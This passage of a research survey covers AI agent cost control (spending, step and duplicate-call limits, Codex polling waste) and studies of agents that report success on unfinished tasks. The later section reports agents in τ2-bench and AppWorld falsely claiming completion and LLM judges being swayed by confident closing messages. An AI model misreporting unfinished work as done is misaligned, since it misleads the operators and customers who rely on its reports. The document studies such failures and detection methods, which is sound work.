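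Churchill argues that the company lacked a hard spending limit that the software checks before every paid call. A billing dashboard or spending alert would only have reported money already spent. He also thinks an agent should stop and ask a person for help when it can't resolve an error. That would have prevented this incident, but an agent that stopped at every error would be little use with unreliable services, where a second attempt often works. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to retry a few times and then ask for help.

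### Codex sessions that paid to wait

In *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, two engineers at the software company Relux Works analyzed their company's own Codex logs. Their analysis began with a session in which one Codex agent had a good reason to repeat itself, because it had handed work to several child agents and was waiting for their results.

An agent can wait for work to finish by notification or by polling. With notification, it ends its turn and the program sends it a message when the work is done. This takes one extra step, however long the wait. With polling, the agent checks repeatedly, and each check requires another model call on the whole history.

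The session used Codex's goal mode, in which a message to the user doesn't end the run. Codex starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn until the goal is complete. It also counts the agent as waiting only if the agent has just checked a running process. A tool for pausing existed, but by default Codex offered it only to GPT-6 Astra. This session ran on Muse Spark 1.3, so the agent had to poll.

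Codex restarted the model 173 times in 48 minutes, about once every 17 seconds. The model read between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time, or about 21 to 81 million in total. The session stopped only when the model's provider returned error 429 (too many requests). Across their logs, the engineers found that an hour of waiting used between 83 and 188 million input tokens. They estimate that half a million could have been enough.

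The logs cover 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026, which used 59.2 billion input tokens in total. The 52 sessions in goal mode used half of those tokens, averaging about 570 million each, compared with about 8 million for the other sessions. Some of this gap is expected, because people probably choose goal mode for their longest jobs. At the measured rates, three to seven hours of waiting per session would account for all the tokens in the goal-mode sessions. Polling could easily be a large part of the total, but a session's token count doesn't show how much went to polling and how much to useful work.

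The bill was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. The provider's cache supplied 97.8% of the input tokens, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input when customers pay by the token. The engineers instead had a $200 subscription, whose weekly limit depends on an unpublished formula. They used up that limit fifteen times over the summer, typically 23 hours after it reset. They haven't published the logs, but they link their claims about how goal mode works to Codex's public source code. Their analysis applies to version 0.154, and later versions may behave differently.

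### Which limits would have worked

A loop that doesn't end has to be stopped while the agent is running. Checks that wait for the end of the run can't catch it, because there is no end state for an outcome check to test or reply for a reply-only judge to read. If the Codex agent had eventually collected the results from its child agents, both checks could have passed the run without showing what the waiting had cost.

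The table compares four common stopping rules on the three cases.

| Rule | bisheng's wrapper | Accounting agent | Codex polling | Legitimate work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Stops it if the count includes calls inside the wrapper | Stops it early if every paid call counts as a step | Stops it if the count continues across restarts | Long tasks with many useful steps |
| Time limit | Stops it if the clock can interrupt the wrapper | Stops it, but only after heavy spending | Stops it if the limit is under 48 minutes | Slow builds, tests and other waits |
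| Duplicate-call limit | Stops it only if the model repeats the same search | Unknown | Stops it if the status doesn't change | Polling and retries |
| Spending limit | Stops it if the total includes calls inside the wrapper | Stops it early if the check comes before each call | Stops it if the budget covers the whole goal | Expensive jobs that are worth the money |

**Step limits.** With a cap of 100 paid calls, the accounting agent would have spent about $330. In Codex, a cap on the steps within one turn would not have stopped the loop, because each turn was short and the count would have restarted with the next one. A cap of 100 restarts for the whole goal would have ended the session after about 28 minutes. The right cap is hard to choose because an agent that edits a large codebase may need hundreds of useful steps.

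**Time limits** work badly when an agent spends quickly. At the accounting agent's average pace, a ten-minute limit would still have allowed 2,500 calls and more than $8,000 in charges. In the Codex session, a one-hour limit would never have taken effect, and a shorter one would have abandoned the child agents the user was waiting for. Teams still need a time limit because it is the only one of the four limits that can end a call that never returns. While such a call hangs, the agent takes no further steps and repeats nothing, and the software may record no new spending.

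**Duplicate-call limits.** The OpenHands limit of four identical pairs of call and result would have ended the Codex run in little more than a minute, if each restart led to one check and the status stayed the same. The limit would never apply if the agent instead read the last lines of a growing log file, because every result would be new. The bisheng wrapper is also hard to catch this way because it copies the search request into the tool message as the result, so a new query always produces a new result.

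**Spending limits.** A $500 limit would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls, but only if the agent's own software kept a running total, which it can estimate from token counts and a price list. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a call in the activity log within minutes, but the call's cost reaches the billing data a day later. A limit based on billing data could therefore have let the agent run for the whole hour.

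Calls that run at the same time create another problem. If fifty calls all check the total before any of them has added its cost, all fifty go ahead. The software can prevent this by reserving money before each call. Let *B* be the budget, *s* the amount already spent, *r* the amount reserved for calls in progress and *c* the most that the next call could cost. The call may go ahead only if

*s* + *r* + *c* ≤ *B*

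For a model call, the prompt length and the cap on reply length determine *c*. For other paid services, *c* has to be a fixed price or a cautious estimate.

A budget can also be set in tokens, which suits a subscription with no price per call. A budget of five million tokens would have ended the Codex session after between 11 and 42 restarts. But goal-mode sessions averaged 570 million tokens, so a budget that small would probably have stopped many useful sessions too. Relux Works recommends a budget for every goal, and the right size will depend on the job.

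Churchill also proposes capping the rate of calls. A cap of ten calls a minute would have limited the accounting agent to 600 calls in an hour, at a cost of about $2,000, and given someone time to notice. The same cap would not have affected Codex, which restarted the model fewer than four times a minute but was costly because each prompt was long.

A spending limit is probably the best of these rules to rely on, provided it is set at a point every paid call must pass through, such as a gateway. There it covers feedback paths developers overlooked, including loops hidden inside a wrapper. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks set default budgets and apply them across the whole feedback path, so that developers don't have to remember to turn them on.

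Polling needs a different remedy, because a limit can only cut the wait short. Relux Works suggests making the pause tool available to other models and having the agent wait for all its child processes with a single call. The engineers were introducing these changes at their company but had not yet tested them at scale. If agents no longer had to poll, teams could use stricter duplicate-call limits with less risk of stopping useful work.

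None of these limits reverses what the agent has already done. With a $500 limit, the accounting agent could still have made about 150 calls, and even a few bad writes to a billing database may disrupt transactions. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a separate check would then apply.

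## Token and time costs that a correct answer hides

A run can stop by itself, stay within every limit and pass its outcome check, and still cost several times what it should have. Seeing the waste requires comparing the run with others of the same task, and few teams repeat a task that has already succeeded. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison across 16,000 runs. Eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, ran in the OpenHands coding agent and attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. The benchmark uses real GitHub issues, with tests that check the agent's fix.

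### Same task, different bill

On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. That was the largest gap among 4,000 pairings of a model with a task, so a team is unlikely to see it in ordinary use, though later papers tend to quote it.

To test whether spending more improves accuracy, Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task from cheapest to most expensive and compared the success rates at each rank. Each task appears once at every rank, so hard tasks can't distort the comparison. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy declined in the runs that used more of them.

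A tighter budget might still do harm, because it could stop an agent that would have recovered from a wrong turn. An agent uses more tokens and time after a wrong turn, but the stuck agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments did sometimes recover.

In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. On the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, about half of the file actions by the more expensive models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeats on the same file. All of those runs pass an outcome check. The exact-repeat rule would also miss many of the repeats, since a file returns new text after the agent edits it. Some repeats are sensible, because rereading a file is a normal way to check an edit.

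A different experiment gives a rough idea of how much money repeated views account for. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built pairs of code repositories that behave alike but differ in tidiness, then ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. The pass rate was the same on both sides. On the tidier code, the agent returned to files it had already edited 34% less often, but it used only 7% to 8% fewer tokens. Repeated views therefore seem more useful as a sign that an agent is unsure of its work than as a measure of waste. (Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose software finds untidy code.)

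Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a task they won't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying. Hard tasks may need more exploration anyway, but difficulty alone can't explain why the increase was so much larger for Kimi-K2, because all the models worked on the same tasks.

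The software around the model also affects cost, even with newer models. On *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of physical engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% in Claude Code at $17.18 per task and 49.3% in Codex at $35.15. The gap in scores is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so a leaderboard that listed only scores would not show that the model cost about twice as much to run in Codex.

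### Work after the answer is right

Agents waste some tokens and time after they have found a correct solution. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave agents 100 programming-contest problems with all the tests, and told them to submit as soon as the tests passed. The researchers later tested every saved version of each solution, which let them divide each successful run into the work before and after the first correct version.

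In Python, the small open-weight model Gemma 4 took a median of 1,820 output tokens to reach a correct solution and then produced 3,628 more. GPT-5.5 took 606 and then produced 42 more, little more than it needs to report that it has finished. Gemma often kept working because it had no confirmation that its solution was correct. In 44 of its solved runs across four languages, it never got a passing test result, and in 43 of those it had never run the test script. On one problem, it had a correct solution by its second turn but kept revising it until time ran out and never submitted anything.

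Stronger agents also have some avoidable token costs. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attached an external controller to Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and gave them sequences of realistic coding tasks. The controller cut the average token cost by 18.4% to 30.9%, with comparable success.

### Why late steps are dear

A wasted step uses more tokens the later it comes, because each step sends the model the whole history again. The agent-loop formula gives the total input over *n* steps as *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, where *p* is the length of the opening prompt and *a* is what each step adds. With *p* = 10,000 and *a* = 2,000, the model reads 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps. If the agent then spends ten more steps polishing a finished answer, the model reads another 1.19 million, about six times the 190,000 it read in the first ten steps.

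Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but under these assumptions it is quadratic, which is still enough to make input most of the traffic. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied the use of coding agents at the software company JetBrains, where the median call to a model had about 400 times as many input tokens as output tokens.

Caching makes the repeated part much cheaper. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, matched Anthropic's bills to its published prices. A token costs 1.25 times the normal input price when the provider first caches it and 0.1 times the normal price each time a later call reuses it. The table applies those prices to the example, assuming that the earlier history is in the cache at every step.

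| Steps | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in tokens at the normal input price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 190,000 | 51,200 |
| 1 to 50 | 2,950,000 | 419,200 |
| 51 to 60 (wasted) | 1,190,000 | 142,000 |

Caching cuts the input bill for the 50-step run to about a seventh. The ten wasted steps still add 34% to the bill with caching, compared with 40% without it. As Bolin explained, caching can make the provider's computation grow only linearly, but the customer pays for the cached history again at every step, so part of the bill still grows quadratically.

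Slow tools can also raise the token bill by letting the cache expire. The cache in Weinberger and Hozez's runs kept its contents for five minutes. If a tool call at step 50 of the example took six minutes, the next step would have to store all 110,000 tokens again, which would cost as much as 137,500 ordinary tokens instead of 13,300. That one slow call would cost almost as much as the ten wasted steps, and nothing in the transcript would look unusual.

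Studies disagree about which kind of token costs the most, partly because their runs differ in length. Bai and colleagues found that rereading the cache was the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs. In Weinberger and Hozez's runs, which averaged about 4.5 turns, storing new text in the cache made up 44.3% of the bill and rereading cached text 35.4%. In the example above, the cost of rereading overtakes the cost of storing at the 23rd step. Prices and models also affect which kind of token costs the most. In Smékal's *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the model Kimi K3 got 96.3% of its input from the cache, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

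### Fewer tokens, higher bill

Several products are meant to cut these costs by shortening what tools return. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested some of them in Claude Code on 103 tasks, with 712 runs for each setup. The most aggressive compressor, an experimental extension of a tool called RTK, cut tool-output tokens by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). Success rates did not clearly differ, so an outcome check would not have revealed the extra cost.

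Part of the explanation is that tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3%. Runs with the compressor also took slightly more turns, averaging 4.69 instead of 4.46, and the agent resends the history on every extra turn.

Agarwal and colleagues cite this result and attribute the higher bill to extra turns in which the agent diagnosed problems and reread what the compressor had removed. Weinberger and Hozez describe this only as a possible mechanism. In a check of 100 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the amount of text removed barely predicted the change in cost, and 87 of the tasks lost less than 0.1% of their tool output. The extension also reordered search results and suggested files to open, so the shortening may not have raised the bill. The safer conclusion is that a count of tokens removed does not show whether a tool saves money.

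Removing whole steps is a more promising way to save. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared coding agents limited to shell commands with agents that could use Python. The Python agents finished in fewer steps, and most of the saving came from fewer model calls rather than cheaper ones. *FlowPlan* (2026) likewise found that methods that avoid repeated interactions save more than methods that use a lot of extra computation to shorten the context.

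### Why a judge misses the cost

As in the refund example, a judge that reads a transcript without the span metadata can't determine how long a call took or what the run cost. The transcript may also omit text that the customer paid for. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models' reasoning without showing it to users.

Retries inside client software are even harder to see. Suppose the shop's payment client retried after timeouts by itself. The agent requests the refund once, the client's first three attempts each time out after 30 seconds, and the fourth succeeds. The transcript contains only one successful call. The tool span would show that the call took more than 90 seconds, but it might not show why, because one span can cover all four attempts unless someone has also instrumented the client.

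For customer-service agents, judged efficiency and measured time can diverge widely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a study mainly about agents that break rules, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated requests to a shop and an airline. They measured average task duration and had GPT-5 judge the efficiency of each run on a scale where 1 is best.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
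|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: seconds per task | 123.6 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Shop: tool calls | 7.8 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Shop: judged efficiency | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Airline: seconds per task | 146.7 | 50.2 | 25.6 |
| Airline: tool calls | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Airline: judged efficiency | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Cao and colleagues summarise GPT-5 as four to five times slower than its rivals, although the individual ratios range from 2.9 to 5.7. GPT-5 still got the highest efficiency score in both settings. The judge wasn't wrong, because the paper defined efficiency by the absence of redundant calls, irrelevant calls and queries made after the task was complete, regardless of speed. The judge received the policy, the task's reference information and the transcript, which is enough to assess efficiency in this sense.

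The judge did fairly well on that narrower question. It marked Kimi down in the airline tasks for repeating identical calls. Cao and colleagues checked 67 of its complaints about unnecessary calls against the actions each task required, and confirmed 60. That check measures precision, not how many unnecessary calls the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs against those of its competitors, and may have favoured its own.

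GPT-5 used about 67,000 tokens per airline task, slightly fewer than either of the other two models, so the delay would not have shown up in the token bill. It also took a similar number of turns, so most of the extra time must have come from each turn taking longer. A team that cares how long customers wait has to measure time separately from cost.

There seems to be no published test of whether a judge does better when it also gets costs and times. The closest work is *ClawTrace* (2026), which turns each run's spans into a short summary for a language model that draws lessons from past runs. The summary includes the cost in dollars, the number of tokens of each type and any tool calls that look redundant. *ClawTrace* treats two calls to the same tool as redundant if their arguments are at least 80% similar, a rule that would also flag an agent paging through a long file.

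*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to find waste. The judge reads the text of each turn's input, reasoning, visible reply and tool calls, and marks every passage the agent could have left out. It can catch an agent that restates an earlier tool result, but not a slow call or a hidden retry, because neither appears in that text.

Researchers could easily test whether cost and time affect a judge's verdict by giving the judge the same transcript twice, once with ordinary figures and once with excessive ones. The judge would probably also need a reference point, since 400,000 tokens may be reasonable for one task and far too many for another. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) proposes recording each step's tokens, latency and price, along with the cost of a feasible alternative. A team that only wants to enforce a fixed limit doesn't need a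 judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes an ordinary software test that fails when a run costs more than a set maximum.

Agarwal and colleagues report that a company paying for agents usually sees its engineers' token counts but not the content of their sessions. Among weeks at JetBrains in which engineers made similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), spending at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times spending at the 10th. The token counts alone were not enough to tell whether the difference was waste or useful work that never led to a commit, such as research and planning.

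### How much a run should cost

To judge whether a run used too many tokens, a team needs to know how many the task normally takes. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that token use depends mostly on the task. After allowing for the programming language, the choice of problem accounted for 73% to 97% of the variance in output tokens, depending on the model. This seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues, who stress how much runs of the same task differ.

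The two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues' percentages are intraclass correlations. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task, the intraclass correlation is

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of variance due to the task depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on how consistent the agent is. In Smékal's 2,700 runs, which repeated each setting 15 times, the costs of repeated runs typically spread by a factor of 1.34. If the logarithms of those costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that much variation between runs, the task accounts for 93% of the variance in log cost if the tasks in a collection spread by a factor of 3 in the same sense, but only 45% if they spread by a factor of 1.3.

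Smékal's figure also fits the twofold average in Bai and colleagues' study. With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. A thirtyfold gap would be practically impossible under the same bell curve. Gaps that large probably come from runs that went wrong, for example by stopping almost immediately or getting stuck.

Wu and colleagues' percentages also have a narrower basis than they appear to. Each model attempted each problem only once in each language, so the study never repeated an identical run. The problems came from programming contests and varied widely in difficulty, and the analysis used the logarithm of output tokens, which reduces the influence of extreme runs. Weinberger and Hozez found that the intraclass correlation of cost across repetitions in Claude Code was only 0.37 to 0.55. Trivedi and Schmitt ran each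 task ten times on each version of the code and dropped 9.7% of the runs for being more than 50% away from the median.

Even a team that controls everything it can will see some variation between runs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that a hosted model is not deterministic even at temperature 0, and that one different tool call can change the rest of the run.

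For a job that runs every day, past costs are the best guide to what a run should cost. If the cost of repeated runs typically varies by a factor of 1.34, an alarm set at 1.8 times the typical cost would go off in about 2% of normal runs, or somewhat more if extreme runs are more common than a bell curve implies. An investigator could check the traces of the runs that set off the alarm for loops, slow tools or repeated edits.

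A new task has no past runs from which to predict its token use, and human estimates of difficulty are of limited help. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between those estimates and the tokens used. Of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task expected to take under 15 minutes.

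The agents did little better at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run commands, then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the problem. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. One reason may be that, under the context-growth formula, an error in the expected number of steps produces a larger error in the token estimate. In the earlier example, an agent that expected 25 steps and took 50 would underestimate its input tokens by a factor of 3.5.

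Estimating a task's cost can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost, and its estimates still correlated moderately with actual costs. An estimate that cheap could help a team decide which tasks need approval before they start, but it would be a poor basis for a fixed price.

Smékal ran a task once with the model's thinking effort set low, at a cost of 11 cents, and used that run to predict the task's cost under other prompts and effort settings. The median error was 36%, compared with 161% for predictions from other tasks alone. Shortening the prompt from a full specification to a bare user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task, without measurably changing how often the agent succeeded.

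The method has been tested on only one model and five tasks, most of which the agent almost always solved. It also requires the agent to do the task to predict its cost, so it makes sense mainly for work that a team will repeat many times or run at a higher effort. In Smékal's data, a budget of 1.9 times the prediction would have covered the average cost in 90% of settings. That budget leaves room for normal variation and would still stop a run like the accounting agent's $50,000 hour near its start.

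## Agents that report success on unfinished tasks

An agent can also stop early, cost little and report work it never did, as the invented refund agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often this happens and whether LLM judges or much simpler programs can catch it. The study uses 9,876 recorded runs from τ2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and 1,879 from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps.

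An agent can report a false success without lying. It may have misread a tool's result, or done the wrong thing and described it accurately. Runs with corrupt success are a separate problem because they pass the outcome check.

### Two ways to label a false success

τ2-bench gives each run a reward of 1 if the final state of the environment matches the task's target and 0 otherwise. Advani took runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these runs, 8,146 passed and 1,730 failed.

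A program sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases: claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and admissions or hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. It labeled a run a false success if the message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. The invented messages below show how the published patterns would sort them.

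| Last message of a failed run | Label |
|---|---|
| "Your refund of $84 is complete." | False success |
| "I'm unable to process this refund." | Honest failure |
| "Your refund of $84 is complete, but I'm unable to process the exchange." | Ambiguous |
| "Your request has been denied." | False success, because "has been" is enough |
| "Shall I proceed?" | Honest failure, though the agent has admitted nothing |

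Mistakes like the last two seem to be uncommon. A person labelled 200 of the failures by reading the full runs and agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them. Most of the 17 disagreements were over messages that mixed claims with hedges. GPT-5 agreed with the person less often, on 83.5%. However, the sample left out the 361 ambiguous runs, which make up 21% of all failures.

The patterns also don't take into account what the agent did. Suppose an airline's policy forbids a refund, but the agent issues it anyway and truthfully confirms it. The run fails because the database no longer matches the target, and the confirmation makes it a false success, even though the customer received the money. An agent that made up the refund would get the same label, although its trace would show that no refund was issued.

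AppWorld runs can be classified without interpreting the agent's wording. When an agent finishes, it writes `success` or `fail` to a status field, and unit tests then check the state of the apps. If the tests fail, the run is a false success if the agent wrote `success` and an honest failure if it wrote `fail`. Advani dropped two of the four agent designs because they never wrote `fail`, and also dropped runs that stopped without writing a status. The remaining 1,879 runs are all failures from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

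### How common false success is

| Setting | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ2-bench, airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | about 10% |
| τ2-bench, retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | about 10% |
| τ2-bench, telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld subset | 1,879 | 75.8% | not comparable |

The AppWorld share is high partly because the subset leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything. The two designs that Advani kept produced 1,042 such runs. If all of them failed, false successes would make up about 49% of the two designs' failures, close to the airline and retail figures.

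The status field would still mislead an operator who relied on it. The same two designs wrote `success` in 2,014 runs, and 1,425 of those runs (71%) failed the tests.

False successes made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, they averaged 23 calls, compared with 37 for honest failures, so these agents seem to have stopped too soon. On the hardest tasks, false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34. A rule that flagged short runs would therefore miss many false successes on hard tasks.

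The share also differed by app, at 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 65.2% for Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task requires an order or a payment. Another possible reason is that a rejected order can return an error, while an agent that picks the wrong songs may get no sign of the mistake.

Across the eight models on τ2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was 30% to 35% for the two Claude models. A model with a high share could still produce few false successes if it rarely failed. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, that reasoning tended to include arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. This shows that reasoning doesn't always prevent false success, but one model is little evidence of whether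 reasoning makes it more or less likely.

### Why telecom might be different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, which involve troubleshooting, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state. If the agent wrongly says the phone works, the customer can object and the conversation continues. This could plausibly prevent false successes, and the 3% figure is consistent with that explanation.

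But τ2-bench has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two domains in more than what the customer can do. Troubleshooting may more often end with a transfer to a human, which the patterns count as an honest failure. The patterns also seem to be written for refunds and bookings, so they would miss "your data connection works again", and the run would count as ambiguous.

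That last problem can't explain the whole gap. Ambiguous runs make up 18% of telecom failures, so even if all of them were false successes, the false-success share would rise only to 21%, less than half the share in the other domains. To explain the rest, the wording patterns would also have to misclassify many false successes as honest failures. Advani treats the effect of verification as a hypothesis, which seems right. A better test would run the same tasks twice, with and without a customer who can check the result.

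### How the judges did

For the judge tests, Advani drew 295 τ2-bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge returned a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence from 0 to 1. A "no" with confidence 0.9 became a failure score of 0.9, and a "yes" with the same confidence became 0.1.

Five models judged the runs under five prompts. The first prompt contained the full run. The second left out the agent's last message, and the third left out all the agent's text but kept the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. The fourth contained the full run with a checklist of things to verify, and the fifth contained the full run with instructions to go through it turn by turn, which makes the model a step judge. Three of the judges also read the full run with the task specification, including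 the actions the benchmark expected. The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Judge | Plain | No last message | Tools only | Checklist | Turn by turn | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
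| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | not run |

No result reached 0.65, and many were indistinguishable from guessing. Each figure comes from about 200 runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts may be noise. Telling the model to go through every turn didn't solve the problem.

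Adding the task specification to the plain prompt raised Sonnet's score by 0.056, from 0.576 to 0.632, and GPT-4o's by 0.041, but made no difference to Llama's. These gains are also within the noise, though a small benefit is still possible. Advani instead compares Sonnet's 0.632 with 0.640, its best score without the specification, and concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it. But the 0.640 comes from a different prompt, which left out the last message.

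Most of the judges were weaker than the agents they assessed, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results are therefore poor evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 would catch.

### Does confident wording fool the judges?

The study's explanation for the low scores is that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Three of its results support this:

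- Three of the judges gave runs that ended with an admission of failure a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on average, than runs that ended with a claim of success, whatever the actual outcome.
- When the judges' scores had to separate false successes from honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. The judges usually rated the honest failure as the worse run, though both had failed.
- GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 honest failures in a confident style and left the tool calls alone. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained explicit signs of failure.

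The first two results are weaker than they look, because an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence of failure, and a sensible judge would also give those runs a higher score. The 0.18 to 0.30 range covers all five prompts, including the one with no text from the agent. Even without the confident wording, the judges rated the honest failures as worse under that prompt, so the tool calls must have influenced them too. One likely reason is that a false success often contains a completed action, while an agent that admits failure may have changed nothing.

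Removing the last message raised the AUROC by an average of 0.03, and removing all of the agent's text raised it by 0.02. The gains should have been much larger if wording were the main problem. The rewriting test is the best evidence for the wording explanation because it changed only the wording. It shows that confident wording can change a verdict, but about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same.

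A rival explanation is that the judges couldn't see the end state. A judge with a transcript can't query the database, and a tool may return the same message for a wrong refund as for a correct one. This explains a lot under the ordinary prompts, where the judge also didn't have the benchmark's list of expected actions, but less when the judge had that list. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent changes the records, so a complete transcript and that list should be enough to find most failures.

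The judges may not have read complete transcripts, though. Advani cut each tool call's arguments to 200 characters and its result to 300 for the detectors, but doesn't say whether the judges read the same shortened text. If they did, order numbers, amounts or error messages could have been missing from it.

On AppWorld, the rival explanation is much stronger. The judges saw only the names of the calls, such as `GET_amazon_cart`, without arguments or results. Two of the three prompts added the task instruction, but no reader could tell from these names whether the agent had paid the right person. All 200 test runs were also failures, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time with equal confidence and get an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4o's best score, which the study presents as a failure, was 0.537, close to that of a perfect judge.

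Sonnet's AppWorld scores, which ranged from 0.274 to 0.368, are harder to excuse. It must have rated the false successes as more credible than the honest failures. Advani suggests that judges treat a long list of calls as a sign of completed work, but does not measure this effect as it does for closing messages. Planting a fault in a correct run is a fairer test of judges, provided the trace contains evidence of the fault.

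### Detectors that count words

Advani also trained ordinary classifiers to recognise false successes from word frequencies, with no language model involved. They use TF-IDF, a standard weighting that gives more importance to words that are common in one document and rare in the others. Here the documents are runs. If a word or pair of words appears *f* times in a run, and in *n* of the *N* runs in the training set, its weight is approximately

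(1 + ln *f*) × (1 + ln(*N*/*n*))

before the program scales each run's weights to the same overall length. If "successfully" appears twice in a run and in half of all runs, it gets a weight of about 2.9. A single "voucher", if only one run in a hundred contains that word, gets 5.6.

A classifier then learns which weights are associated with false success. One version uses logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. Another uses XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees. A neural language model with 184 million parameters did no better than either on new tasks. The table shows how well the two simpler versions generalised on τ2-bench.

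| Test runs | Logistic regression, AUROC | XGBoost, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| From a model absent from training | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| On tasks absent from training | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 |

In a random sample, the same tasks appear in training and testing, so the detector can learn which tasks agents usually fail. Testing on a new model doesn't prevent this if the other models attempted the same tasks. The figures for new tasks, about 0.83, best indicate how well the detector would do on unfamiliar requests in a domain it was trained on.

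Even those figures may partly reflect the mix of domains. Telecom conversations make up 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that scored every telecom conversation below all the others would have an AUROC of 0.71 without detecting any failure. But the detector must be doing more than recognising telecom conversations, because it scored 0.834 on the judges' runs, which Advani balanced across domains as far as the data allowed.

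The evaluation may also be circular, because the labels depend on phrases in the last message, which the detector also uses. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases from XGBoost lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and training it on everything except the last message gave 0.924. So the detector doesn't depend on the exact phrases that defined the labels. But these checks seem to use random samples, where the detector could identify the task from almost any part of the conversation. They don't show how well it would do on a new task without those phrases.

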